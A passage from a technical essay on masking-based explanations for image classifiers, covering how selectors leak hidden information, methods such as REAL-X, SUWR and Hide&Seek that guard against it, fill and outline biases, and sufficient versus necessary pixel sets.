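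The condition is much stricter than it may sound, because it rules out some selectors that do what most people would want. For example, a selector might scan a whole photograph and show whichever region looks most informative. If the photograph has a dog on the left and a lawn on the right, it shows the dog. If a second, clearer dog replaces the lawn, it may show the right side instead, which breaks the condition because the left side hasn't changed. The definitions also cover only whether there is leakage, not how much, so a selector that leaks a hundredth of a bit fails in the same way as one that reveals the digit.

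An experiment by Oosterhuis and colleagues shows that a mask can leak a large amount of information. They used inputs of ten features, each 0 or 1, grouped into five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely approximate the best accuracy that any selector without leakage can reach for a given number of shown features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a method by Arik and Pfister that selects features in several steps, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, which is impossible if the predictor uses only their values. There are 56 masks that show at most two of the ten features, more than enough to encode the label's six possible values.

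REAL-X is a surprising entry on that list because Jethani and colleagues designed it to prevent this. In their test, it had also shown the switch for every input. TabNet did nearly as well when Oosterhuis and colleagues ran the same kind of test, with 99.7% and 98.9% on two of the data sets. Finding the switch therefore doesn't prove that a method has no leakage.

The experiment is deliberately artificial, because every method was trained and scored on all 1,024 inputs. A code learned that way might fail on new data, and Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage often leads to overfitting. But leakage doesn't always do so, since L2X's one-pixel code worked on digits that weren't in its training data.

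### Dimmed pixels are still readable

Soft masks give the predictor another way to use what seems hidden, without needing a code. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 200 and 120, and the mask multiplies both by 0.1. The predictor receives 20 and 12, which both look almost black on a screen, but a network can recover the original difference by using weights ten times as large. If a mask's size is the sum of its values, a mask with the value 0.1 everywhere would count as showing only 10% of the image, even though it removes no information.

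COMET, which Zhang, Lee and Wang published in 2025, uses a soft mask of this kind. It learns to dim the pixels that are uninformative for an already trained classifier, then predicts from the dimmed image. To test whether COMET's predictions depend on what the mask highlights, Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted the mask, swapping its bright and dark areas, before it reached the predictor. They repeated each experiment ten times.

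| Data set | Accuracy, COMET | Accuracy, inverted | Localisation, COMET | Localisation, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 94.12% | 94.27% | 63.73% | 24.23% |
| COCO-10 | 88.43% | 87.98% | 36.43% | 22.69% |
| BAM, pasted object | 89.33% | 89.58% | 82.88% | 28.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.35% | 95.07% | not measured | not measured |
| ImageNet | 70.90% | 69.70% | not measured | not measured |

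On ImageNet-9, the inverted mask highlights the object less than a random mask would, yet accuracy stays the same to within the variation between runs. Inversion clearly lowers accuracy only on the full ImageNet, by 1.2 points. Someone shown the original mask would believe that the answer came from the object, while the inverted mask would lead them to believe that it came mostly from the background. Accuracy is practically the same with either mask, so at least one of these beliefs must be wrong.

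Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that COMET's predictions don't depend on the mask. The inversion test alone doesn't quite establish that the classifier got its answer from the dimmed pixels, though. The highlighted part of the inverted mask covers 30% of an ImageNet-9 picture. About a quarter of that part lies on the object, covering roughly a fifth of the object's area, and the even grid showed how well a predictor can do with a fifth of the pixels if they are spread out. Backgrounds can also contain clues.

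Vandenhirtz and Vogt have more direct evidence from COCO-10. When they kept the 40% of pixels that COMET ranked highest and blacked out the rest, which COMET had only dimmed, its predictor gave its original answer for only 60% of images. Some of the other answers may have changed because the predictor was trained on dimmed pixels and rarely on completely black areas. Vandenhirtz and Vogt consider this unlikely because all the predictors they compared had trained on masked images, but dimmed images are a different kind of input from blacked-out ones.

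## Training a selector that cannot pass on hidden information

A predictor can learn a code hidden in the selector's masks only by training on those masks. If it never trains on them, it learns no meaning for the positions of the shown pixels, and the selector gains nothing by using positions as signals. Jethani and colleagues built REAL-X on this idea.

### A predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X trains its two networks on different masks:

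predictor: maximise the average of log f(y | xᵣ)

selector: maximise the average of log f(y | xₘ) − λ‖m‖

The random mask r shows each unit with probability one half, whatever the image contains. The selector produces the mask m. In every training step, REAL-X draws both masks for a small batch of images, then updates the predictor using r and the selector using m. The selector's update depends on the predictor's output but leaves the predictor unchanged. Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor first and the selector afterwards, which worked about as well.

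Because r is independent of the image, the choice of visible pixels carries no information about the label during the predictor's training. Jethani and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained predictor would learn p(y | x_S), the probability of each label given only the visible values, for every possible set S of visible pixels. They train their evaluator, EVAL-X, in the same way.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate from the same pixels. EVAL-X was only 50.3% accurate from the pixels INVASE selected, and 56.9% from those BASE-X selected. The seven-point gap for REAL-X is odd, because its predictor and EVAL-X had the same kind of training. The selector may have learned to select pixels that REAL-X's own predictor happens to handle well. On the artificial lists of eleven numbers, the gap was at most 1.5 points.

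Random masks cover the possible selections much better for short lists than for images. A list of eleven numbers has 2,048 possible masks, so each comes up often in training. A random mask over 784 pixels shows 392 of them on average and almost always between 350 and 434, so the predictor practically never trains on a selection of 50 pixels. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this is why REAL-X loses accuracy quickly when a higher penalty makes its selections sparser. The guarantee doesn't require showing each pixel with probability one half, though. Choosing the share of visible pixels at random for each mask would add nearly empty masks to the training and still keep the masks unrelated to the image.

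REAL-X also selects more numbers than necessary. On the first artificial data set, 10.7% of the numbers it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the predictor having to work with random selections.

### Whether REAL-X leaks

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage, because its predictor trains separately. Two years earlier, Oosterhuis and colleagues had concluded that REAL-X does leak information, because it was one of the methods that exceeded the limit for selectors without leakage on their ten-feature problem.

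They found that limit by linear programming, a standard way to minimise a weighted sum under linear constraints. A selector without leakage has a single probability for each masked input. With ten features that are each 0, 1 or hidden, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 masked inputs. For each of the 1,024 complete inputs, the probabilities of all its masks must add to 1. A computer can solve a problem of this size, but each extra feature triples the number of masked inputs, which makes the method impractical for images.

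A small example shows that the two conclusions are compatible. An image has ten patches and belongs to one of two equally common classes, A and B. Each patch looks like A or B and matches the true class 60% of the time. Given the class, the patches are independent. A predictor trained on random masks learns to assign A a 60% probability when the only visible patch looks like A.

Suppose the selector reads all ten patches and shows one that agrees with the majority. The predictor still names the class that the patch looks like, regardless of which patch it receives, but it is now right whenever the majority is right. At least six of the ten patches match the true class with probability 63.3%. Exactly five match with probability 20.1%, in which case the selector can only choose between the two classes at random. The accuracy is therefore 63.3% + 10.0% = 73.3%, the same as for a predictor that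 receives all ten patches.

REAL-X's training rewards this behaviour. Showing a random patch gives an average prediction loss of 0.673, and showing one that agrees with the majority lowers it to 0.619 with the same predictor. The behaviour is also leakage by the definition in the previous section, because the selector's choice depends on patches that the mask hides. For example, two images can have the same third patch, which looks like A, while most patches look like A in the first image and like B in the second. The selector may show the third patch alone in the first image but never in the second.

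| How the selector chooses | Patches shown on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One patch at random | 1 | 60.0% |
| One patch that agrees with the majority of all ten | 1 | 73.3% |
| As many agreeing patches as the majority's lead | 2.9 | 73.3% |
| Patches in a fixed order until five look like the same class | 7.4 | 73.3% |
| All ten patches | 10 | 73.3% |

Only the second and third of these selectors leak hidden information. The fourth needs more than seven times as many patches as the second to reach the same accuracy, because it has to collect the votes without leaking any.

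The third selector reveals a problem with the usual objective, which is to find the smallest mask that keeps the whole image's probabilities. If eight patches look like A and two look like B, A leads by six. Showing six patches that look like A gives a 91.9% probability of A, the same as the whole image, so this mask meets the objective. The selector has no label leakage, because knowing its rule doesn't change the 91.9%. It does have feature leakage, because the rule implies that the four hidden patches are evenly split between A and B. The reader sees six patches that look like A and neither of the two that look like B. A selector without leakage would have to show all ten patches to match the whole image's probabilities every time.

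The same selective showing can beat the limit on the ten-feature problem. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. If the label is 1, the selector can show two zeros from different pairs, and a predictor that relies only on those values will estimate 1.125. If the label is 4, it can show two ones from different pairs, for an estimate of 4.125. About 66% of inputs have one of these two labels, and for them two features give nearly the right answer without any code. Oosterhuis and colleagues changed REAL-X's loss to squared error for this test, but selective showing also lowers the original loss.

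Ellinson and colleagues are therefore right that REAL-X's predictor can't learn to decode the mask, and Oosterhuis and colleagues are right that the method's selections can still depend on what they hide. The second problem also matters to a reader who wants to know whether the shown patch is good evidence. Comparing the predictor's accuracy with its probabilities is a partial check for this problem. In the example, the predictor gives its answers a probability of 60% but is right 73% of the time. If a predictor trained on random masks is clearly more accurate on the selector's masks than its probabilities imply, label leakage is a likely cause, although very sparse masks can also distort those probabilities.

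### Choosing each unit from what is already visible

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", restricts the selector instead of the predictor. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty mask.
2. Compute a probability of stopping from the values shown so far, and decide by a random draw.
3. If the draw says to continue, compute a probability for every hidden unit, again only from the values shown so far. Draw the next unit from these probabilities and show it.
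4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a draw ends the process or the number of steps reaches a maximum T. The predictor then answers from the final mask.

The proof that SUWR has no leakage adds up all the ways of arriving at a given mask. For a mask that shows only units a and b, there are two orders:

p(a and b | x) = [c(a | nothing) × c(b | xₐ) + c(b | nothing) × c(a | x_b)] × stop(xₐ, x_b)

Here c is the probability of continuing and choosing that unit next, and stop is the probability of stopping. The formula uses only the values of a and b. The same holds for larger masks, since every step in building a mask uses only values that the final mask shows. The probability of the mask therefore can't depend on hidden values or on the label, which is the condition for no leakage.

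The proof would fail if SUWR could hide a value it had already uncovered. In the café example, a selector could then uncover the temperature, use it to decide to show hot chocolate sales, and hide the temperature again, so the final mask would depend on a value it doesn't show. A simpler design that scores every possible mask using only its visible values would also fail. To turn the scores into probabilities, it would have to divide each one by the total over all masks, and that total depends on the hidden values.

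The guarantee covers the selection procedure regardless of training, so even a badly trained SUWR selector doesn't leak hidden information. Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector by drawing a full sequence of T masks for each image and ignoring the decisions to stop. They then weight the loss at each step by the probability that SUWR would have stopped there. They can train the selector and predictor together because the choice of mask holds no extra information for the predictor to learn.

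SUWR also rules out some harmless selections. Suppose that in every input, exactly one of three features is 1 and the other two are 0. A selector could show only the 1 without leaking anything, since the 1 already implies that the others are 0. SUWR can't do this reliably, because it may uncover a 0 first and then has to keep it. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every selector that doesn't leak when every combination of feature values is possible, but they could not prove one of the inequalities this requires.

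### The first choice is blind

At the first step nothing is visible, so SUWR chooses the first unit with the same probabilities for every image. It can learn which position is most useful on average, but its first choice can't depend on where the dog is in a particular image.

This seems like a defect of the algorithm, but any selector without leakage has the same limitation if it may show only one unit and all combinations of values are possible. With two units, the condition requires

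p(show 1 | x₁) + p(show 2 | x₂) = 1

for every pair of values. If x₁ changes while x₂ stays the same, the second term can't change, so the first can't either. The probability of showing unit 1 is therefore the same for all images. In the ten-patch example, this means that a selector without leakage can't get beyond 60% with one patch.

The selector chooses the first patch blindly, because it helps across the data set. A reader therefore can't learn anything about a particular image from that patch's presence in its mask, though the patch's contents may still have been important to the prediction. SUWR figures number the patches in the order of selection, so a reader can identify the first one.

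The blind choice did no harm on the artificial data with a switch, where SUWR consistently learned to show the switch first and then the numbers that the switch made relevant. TabNet, which also selects in steps, usually showed the switch later.

The steps also show how the prediction developed, because the predictor can output its probabilities after each one. In the sandal example, the prediction was already correct after the third patch, but SUWR selected more patches and the prediction became more certain. For a handwritten 0, four patches were enough for a confident prediction, and the probability of stopping was high at that point. The steps reliably record which values were available at each point, but they don't explain how the network combined them.

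### How accurate SUWR is

Oosterhuis and colleagues first compared the methods on lists of eleven numbers, with separate lists for training and testing. They measured the probability that the predictor ranks a random case with label 1 above a random case with label 0. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Numbers used by the two rules | All numbers shown | REAL-X | SUWR | Only the relevant numbers shown |
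|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–6 | 0.558 | 0.748 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| 1–2 and 7–10 | 0.662 | 0.774 | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| 3–6 and 7–10 | 0.692 | 0.842 | 0.896 | 0.902 |

SUWR scored within 0.01 of a predictor that receives exactly the relevant numbers. It selected the switch every time and found at least 97% of the relevant numbers. On the first data set, 20% of the numbers it selected were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. Part of SUWR's lead over REAL-X may come from differences in tuning, because Jethani and colleagues reported 0.782 for REAL-X on this data set, above the 0.748 in the table.

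On images, Oosterhuis and colleagues compared SUWR with REAL-X and with the concrete autoencoder, which selects the same locations in every image. They left out L2X and INVASE because both had behaved unrealistically in the earlier digit test. Each method trained on 60,000 images and classified 10,000 new ones, and the results are averages over three runs. The paper plots the accuracies as curves and doesn't list their values.

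SUWR's curve lies above the other two on both the digits and Fashion-MNIST. SUWR comes close to the accuracy of a predictor that receives whole images, although its own predictor receives only a fraction of the pixels. Its lead over the fixed selection is larger on Fashion-MNIST than on the digits, probably because digits always occupy the centre of the image and differ in similar places, while a bag and a boot differ in many ways.

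REAL-X was less accurate than even the fixed selection on both collections. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage led it to overfit and that the random masks in training hindered it. The second explanation seems more likely for these images, because the comparison used masks of a few dozen pixels or fewer than a dozen patches, while REAL-X's predictor had trained on images that were about half visible. If so, the lower accuracy comes from this particular training scheme, and training on sparse masks more often might close much of the gap.

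### Filling hidden values with random draws

Hide&Seek lets the two networks train together but makes it hard for the predictor to tell which values are hidden. The predictor receives, for each pixel,

z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂

where m is the mask value between 0 and 1, x is the pixel's true value, and x̂ is the value of the same pixel in a randomly chosen training image.

The ice cream seller example from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose half of all days are warm enough for sales, and the selector hides the temperature on cold days. If the filling is fixed, the predictor can treat it as a sign of cold and always be right. If the filling is drawn at random, half of the cold days get a warm temperature. The predictor then receives a warm temperature on 75% of days, a third of which are actually cold, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The selector therefore does better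 by showing the temperature.

Ellinson and colleagues state a stronger guarantee for an ideal version, in which the mask is strictly yes-or-no and the replacements come from the true distribution of the hidden values given the shown ones. They argue that the filled input then has the same distribution as real data, so leakage is impossible. However, their derivation treats the set of shown features as fixed. A selector chooses that set after reading the values, so the filled inputs can have a different distribution from real ones. In the ice cream example, the draws meet the ideal condition if temperature is the only feature, yet the predictor receives warm temperatures on 75% of days when only 50% are warm. Ellinson and colleagues note the same problem for another way of drawing replacements, but not for this guarantee.

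The guarantee also covers only what the predictor can detect. Hide&Seek's selector reads the whole input and can base its selection on values it then hides, so it fails the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues for the same reason REAL-X does.

In practice, Hide&Seek uses soft masks and draws each replacement independently of the other values. Ellinson and colleagues argue that the predictor would have to learn how all the features relate before it could recognise a replacement. They tested this on the artificial lists by giving the eleven numbers correlations of up to 0.9, and Hide&Seek still showed the switch at least 99.4% of the time. Photographs may be a harder test, because a replaced pixel in a patch of blue sky takes its colour from an unrelated picture, and a network could probably learn to notice it.

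Hide&Seek also needs a gradually increasing penalty, because a strong penalty early in training can make the selector converge to a poor solution. The penalty at step t of T is (t/T)² times its final value. On the artificial data, Hide&Seek found 97.7% of the relevant numbers with this schedule, but only 78.4% with a penalty that rose linearly. Training and explaining 10,000 lists each took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

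### What Hide&Seek shows on digits

The digit experiment uses only 3s and 8s, with 11,172 images for training and 1,397 for testing. Ellinson and colleagues compared Hide&Seek with REAL-X, INVASE and two widely used methods that score each pixel, SHAP and LIME. All five classifiers were at least 99.1% accurate. Ellinson and colleagues judged that only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left arcs, but they had no measured ground truth for these images.

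Hide&Seek's masks seem likely to be scattered, because nothing in the method favours neighbouring pixels. This is unconfirmed, because the published red squares come from a sliding window that produces compact squares however the underlying pixels are arranged.

The masks may not be very sparse either. Ellinson and colleagues tried six penalties and kept the one with the highest accuracy, which was the lowest of the six. At that setting, showing all 784 pixels in full adds only 0.05 to the loss. They report that the marked patches were largely similar for all six penalties, which supports the ranking of the pixels but doesn't show how many pixels the predictor needed.

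### P2P under the same condition

Vandenhirtz and Vogt describe REAL-X and SUWR as attempts to stop the selector from encoding predictions, but P2P uses neither. Its selector reads the whole image, and its predictor trains on the selector's masks.

P2P breaks the no-leakage condition, like the selector in the earlier dog and lawn example, because a second dog in a hidden region would probably change which regions it selects. To meet the condition, P2P would have to ignore the content of the regions it hides, and then it couldn't choose regions for their content. The predictor can therefore infer something about a region from the fact that it is hidden, such as that it probably contains no dog.

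Hidden information can leak in two other ways. SLIC computes its regions from the whole image, so the outline of a visible region can depend on hidden pixels beside it. P2P also enlarges the mask until the predictor is certain enough. A larger mask may drop regions that a smaller one included, so the decision to continue can depend on regions that the final mask hides.

The mask could leak a 작은 hint, such as that a hidden lawn contains no second dog, or it could encode the breed. Training the predictor on random sets of regions, as REAL-X does, would prevent the selector from encoding the breed. This training should also be easier with about 100 regions than with 50,176 pixels, provided some of the random sets are small. The SUWR approach is harder to combine with superpixels, because their borders already depend on the whole image before the first selection. The borders of fixed square patches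 don't depend on the image, so a square grid is better suited to a strict guarantee against leakage, even though its squares cut through objects.

### How far these methods have been scaled

REAL-X has been the easiest to apply to larger images because its selector makes all its choices at once. Jethani and colleagues used it on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, with 16 × 16 super-pixels as units. A network that received the whole X-ray was 78.0% accurate. EVAL-X was between 51.7% and 54.0% accurate when it received the selections of L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, little better than guessing, and was more accurate with those of REAL-X. Radiologists also preferred REAL-X's selections. Vandenhirtz and Vogt later tested REAL-X on ImageNet-9, where it was about five points less accurate than a network that received whole images.

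The largest images in the Hide&Seek experiments are the 28 × 28 digits. When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant numbers to the artificial lists, Hide&Seek became much worse at finding the relevant ones on the data sets with a switch. Its F1 score, which is 100 only if a method finds every relevant number and selects no others, was between 66 and 77, close to REAL-X's score of 68. Averaging the masks of ten separately trained models raised the score to between 73 and 79.

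Oosterhuis and colleagues also stop at 28 × 28 pixels and leave larger images to future work. The main obstacle is that SUWR runs its selector once per step. They suggest a lightweight selector that chooses several units at once. Choosing ten units per step would cut the number of steps to a tenth, but SUWR would choose each of the ten without using the contents of the other nine, and it would choose the first ten without using any of the image. With 16 × 16 patches on a 224 × 224 photograph, a mask of 20 patches takes 20 steps if SUWR adds them one at a time. That number of steps seems practical, but whether 20 patches would be enough depends on how many of them SUWR uses to find the object.

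## Masking a classifier that was trained on whole images

REAL-X, SUWR and Hide&Seek all train a predictor on partly hidden images. That doesn't help someone explain a classifier already in use, because a newly trained predictor would be a different model. They can only give masked images to the existing classifier and record its outputs. Because that classifier was trained on whole photographs, its outputs may depend on the fill or the outline of the hidden area as well as on the remaining pixels.

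Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 correctly classifies a whole photograph as a flatworm. When they black out some of the patches, its prediction changes to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they hide. The "crossword puzzle" prediction came from hiding patches at random, which left black squares that look rather like a crossword.

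Jain and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out 16 × 16 patches. With half of each photograph hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when they hid the patches that seemed least relevant first. So a patch may be unimportant even if hiding it changes the prediction. A good mask can also fail a test of sufficiency, because the black squares affect the prediction more than the visible patches do.

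### Black, grey, blurred and generated fills

Masked patches are often filled with black because an input of zero seems neutral, but Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for this choice. Their results were much the same with the average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. They also tried eight fill colours with LIME, which hides random sets of patches and uses the classifier's outputs to estimate how much each patch matters. For ResNet-50, the top patches under two different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen patches would.

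Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that filling masked regions with grey worked somewhat better than filling them with black. But any single colour can count as evidence for some class. With black filling, ResNet-50 often misclassified prairie grouse as black grouse. A reported fill value of 0 is ambiguous unless the report also specifies when it was applied, because 0 is black before the usual rescaling of pixel values and roughly the average colour after it.

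Blurring causes less bias but leaves more of the image's information visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it. A selection that is sufficient against a blurred background may therefore depend on information in that background.

Another option is to fill in the hidden part with a generative model, as Yi and colleagues did. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that this can leak hidden information, since a model may replace a dog's hidden snout with another snout. "Leak" is slightly misleading, because a generator that receives only the visible pixels can't add information about the original snout beyond what those pixels imply. But the new snout does restore the kind of evidence that the test was meant to remove. Generated fills are therefore suitable for finding out what the visible pixels imply about the class, but not whether the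 classifier can do without a snout.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, raise a more general objection to generative models. When a second network supplies part of an explanation, it is hard to tell what comes from the classifier and what comes from the generator. They discuss images altered to change a classifier's answer, but the same difficulty arises with fills.

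### What the outline gives away

The outline of a mask can suggest what it hides, for example when it has the shape of a pair of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object in each photograph exactly along its border. They then cut the mask into four quarters of 112 × 112 pixels and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask hides the same number of pixels, but its outline carries little useful information. Accuracy should be clearly higher with this mask because it may leave part of the object visible. If it isn't, the original mask's outline probably helped the classifier identify the object.

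With black or grey filling, the difference was small for sunglasses and obelisks. The fill colour probably contributed too, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher when the mask covered exactly the area of the shirt.

The mask's outline can also help the classifier when the mask shows only the object. For example, the selected superpixels may reproduce the object's shape even if the pixels inside it are uninformative.

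The arrangement of the hidden pieces also matters. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over the range from nothing hidden to everything hidden. The last column is for layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi propose.

| What they hid, and in what order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 patches, at random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| 16 × 16 patches, most important first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
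| SLIC regions, at random | 34.7% | 41.8% | 54.2% |
| SLIC regions, most important first | 20.0% | 23.4% | 29.4% |

When black or grey squares covered the hidden patches, hiding patches at random hurt the classifier more than hiding the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important patches tend to lie together, while scattered black squares resemble a maze or a crossword. A trained classifier may therefore do badly on a scattered selection of patches for reasons unrelated to the evidence in those patches.

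### Leaving the hidden part out of the computation

A mask can drop whole patches from a vision transformer's input. The transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with patches dropped kept its original prediction far more often than ResNet-50 did. On the three masked flatworm pictures, it predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. Part of this advantage comes from the type of network, because the transformer was also less biased than ResNet-50 when they blacked out the patches instead.

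Dropping tokens makes the fill colour irrelevant, but it doesn't fully remove the outline. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle infer which ones are missing. To hide a superpixel, Jain and colleagues drop every token that contains any of its pixels, which hides more of the image than the mask specifies.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and can't skip a hole. Layer masking gets close to skipping it by applying the mask again at every layer:

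1. Set the hidden values to zero, then fill a narrow strip just inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring visible values.
2. Run the layer on the result.
3. Treat an output as visible if its filter covered at least one visible input, and as hidden otherwise.
4. When the network finally averages over the whole image, divide by the visible share.

The strip in step 1 prevents an abrupt change from image to zeros, which would activate the filters that detect edges. Step 3 keeps outputs that mix visible and hidden inputs because discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer. A 3 × 3 filter would remove one pixel from each side, so a lone 16 × 16 patch would disappear after eight layers. If a quarter of the final map is visible, the plain average is only a quarter of its usual size, so step 4 divides it by 0.25 to restore the scale.

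With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image hidden in random 16 × 16 patches. In the outline test, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy when it hid the object exactly and the highest with the rearranged mask, so its outline seems to reveal the least about the object. Layer masking changes how each layer runs, so strictly speaking its predictions come from a modified version of the trained classifier, although the learned weights are the same.

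Training can also prepare a network for masks. Jain and colleagues removed much of the bias by retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, but this produces a different network from the one being explained. Common training recipes erase parts of the images, so some finished classifiers have already been trained on images with grey rectangles. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey filling well but still used the mask's outline for classes such as sunglasses.

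Both remedies date from 2022, but some later tools have not adopted them. ReX, which researchers at King's College London used in studies published in 2025 and 2026, still sets hidden pixels to a constant, normally 0.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Testing one mask takes a single run of the classifier, but a finely divided image has too many possible masks to find the smallest sufficient one by testing them all. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole and colleagues instead divide the image into a grid of patches and use a beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising combinations at each step and builds the next ones from those. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* applies this search to superpixels. In both papers, a combination must keep a chosen share of the original class probability when the rest of the image is blurred,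 and no smaller part of it may do so.

The results form a structured attention graph, which shows several sufficient combinations of patches for one image. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the graph also shows what happens when one or two patches are missing from each combination. A reader can thus learn which patches a combination needs to remain sufficient.

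ReX, the tool from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, looks for sets of pixels instead. In full, it works in four stages:

1. Divide the image into four parts at random and test all 16 combinations of shown and hidden parts.
2. Give credit to the parts in combinations that keep the original class, divide those parts further and test again.
3. Repeat the process from different random divisions, 20 times by default, so that credit builds up on the pixels that appear most often in successful combinations.
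4. Rank the pixels by credit and add them to a blank image in that order until the classifier gives the original class.

The resulting set is certain to be sufficient with that fill. It is only approximately minimal, because finding an exact minimum is computationally intractable.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) use ReX and raise two objections to structured attention graphs. First, a grid gives sets that are minimal only at the level of patches, so a set may include many pixels that the classifier doesn't need. Second, a combination of patches can pass even if the classifier no longer gives the original answer. For example, if the classifier gives "ladybug" a probability of 46% on the whole image and the required share is 90%, a combination passes if "ladybug" still gets 41.4%, even if another class gets 55%.

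ReX rules this out by requiring the original class to rank first, but it doesn't require any particular confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies as "washbasin" with 60% confidence. In the sufficient set, the confidence is 4%, which can still be the highest among a thousand classes. Few people would call that enough evidence for a washbasin, so Kelly and Chockler add an optional minimum, expressed as a share of the original confidence. This is much like the threshold in structured attention graphs. Requiring both the original class and a minimum confidence seems better than either rule alone.

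### How set size differs between models

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake compared the ReX sets of 15 models, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the range within each family for the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Family | Average share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
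| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured their overlap by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes. For the best model of each family, the coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap, since a set covering 5.4% of the image would score only 0.38 against one covering 23%, even if it lay entirely inside the larger set.

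Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. I doubt this explains them in general, because the models with the smallest sets were among the most accurate on these photographs. The paper acknowledges that set size may also depend on how well a model handles blank areas. Nearly every image that ReX tests is unlike the training data, and a model that can't handle such images will need more pixels before it gives its original answer. ConvNext-V2 and EVA both learned to predict hidden parts of images during pre-training, which may have helped them. A model that gives its original answer from only 5% of the pixels may therefore still use others when it classifies the whole photograph.

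### Why a sufficient set can leave evidence out

Suppose a classifier recognises birds by adding up evidence in log-odds. The total is −2 when the whole image is hidden, and the beak, the wing and the tail each add 3 when visible. The whole image gives −2 + 9 = 7, a probability of 99.9%. Any one part alone gives 1, or 73%, and any two give 4, or 98%.

If the mask only has to keep the answer "bird", each part is sufficient by itself. A mask that shows only the beak is then correct, but it leaves out two thirds of the evidence the classifier added up. If the mask must keep 90% of the original probability, one part is not enough, and each of the three pairs is a minimal sufficient set. In both cases there are three minimal sufficient sets, and a single mask shows one of them.

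A real classifier can have several minimal sufficient sets for one image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* shows three for a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater. ReX can also find several sets in an image, but Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked one for each model. They don't claim that this set contains everything the model used.

Kelly and Chockler define two more kinds of set to capture what sufficiency does not. Here, N(x) is the class that the classifier gives the whole image x, x_S is the image with everything outside the set S hidden, and x₋S is the image with only S hidden.

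- S is sufficient if N(x_S) = N(x).
- S is necessary if N(x₋S) ≠ N(x).
- S is complete if it is both.

In each case S must also be minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the same condition. "Necessary" describes the set as a whole, meaning that hiding all of it changes the answer. The table compares the bird classifier with a stricter one that starts at −8 and so needs all three parts to reach a positive total.

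| Kind of set | Starts at −2 | Starts at −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | beak, wing or tail | all three together |
| Necessary | all three together | beak, wing or tail |
| Complete | all three together | all three together |

The complete set includes all the evidence in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the parts can replace one another. Determining that also requires the sufficient and necessary sets.

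In real classifiers, evidence doesn't simply add up. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with 46% confidence. ReX finds a small set of pixels that is sufficient for "ladybug" when everything else is hidden. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the whole photograph is labeled "ladybug". Hiding the complete set gives "leaf beetle".

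If a set of pixels kept the class whatever else was visible, it would have to share at least one pixel with every necessary set, meaning every set whose removal changes the class. Otherwise, hiding the necessary set would leave the sufficient one untouched, and the class would have to both change and stay the same. A set tested only on a blank background may share no pixels with a necessary set, so a reader who looks at the mask may see none of the pixels whose removal would change the class.

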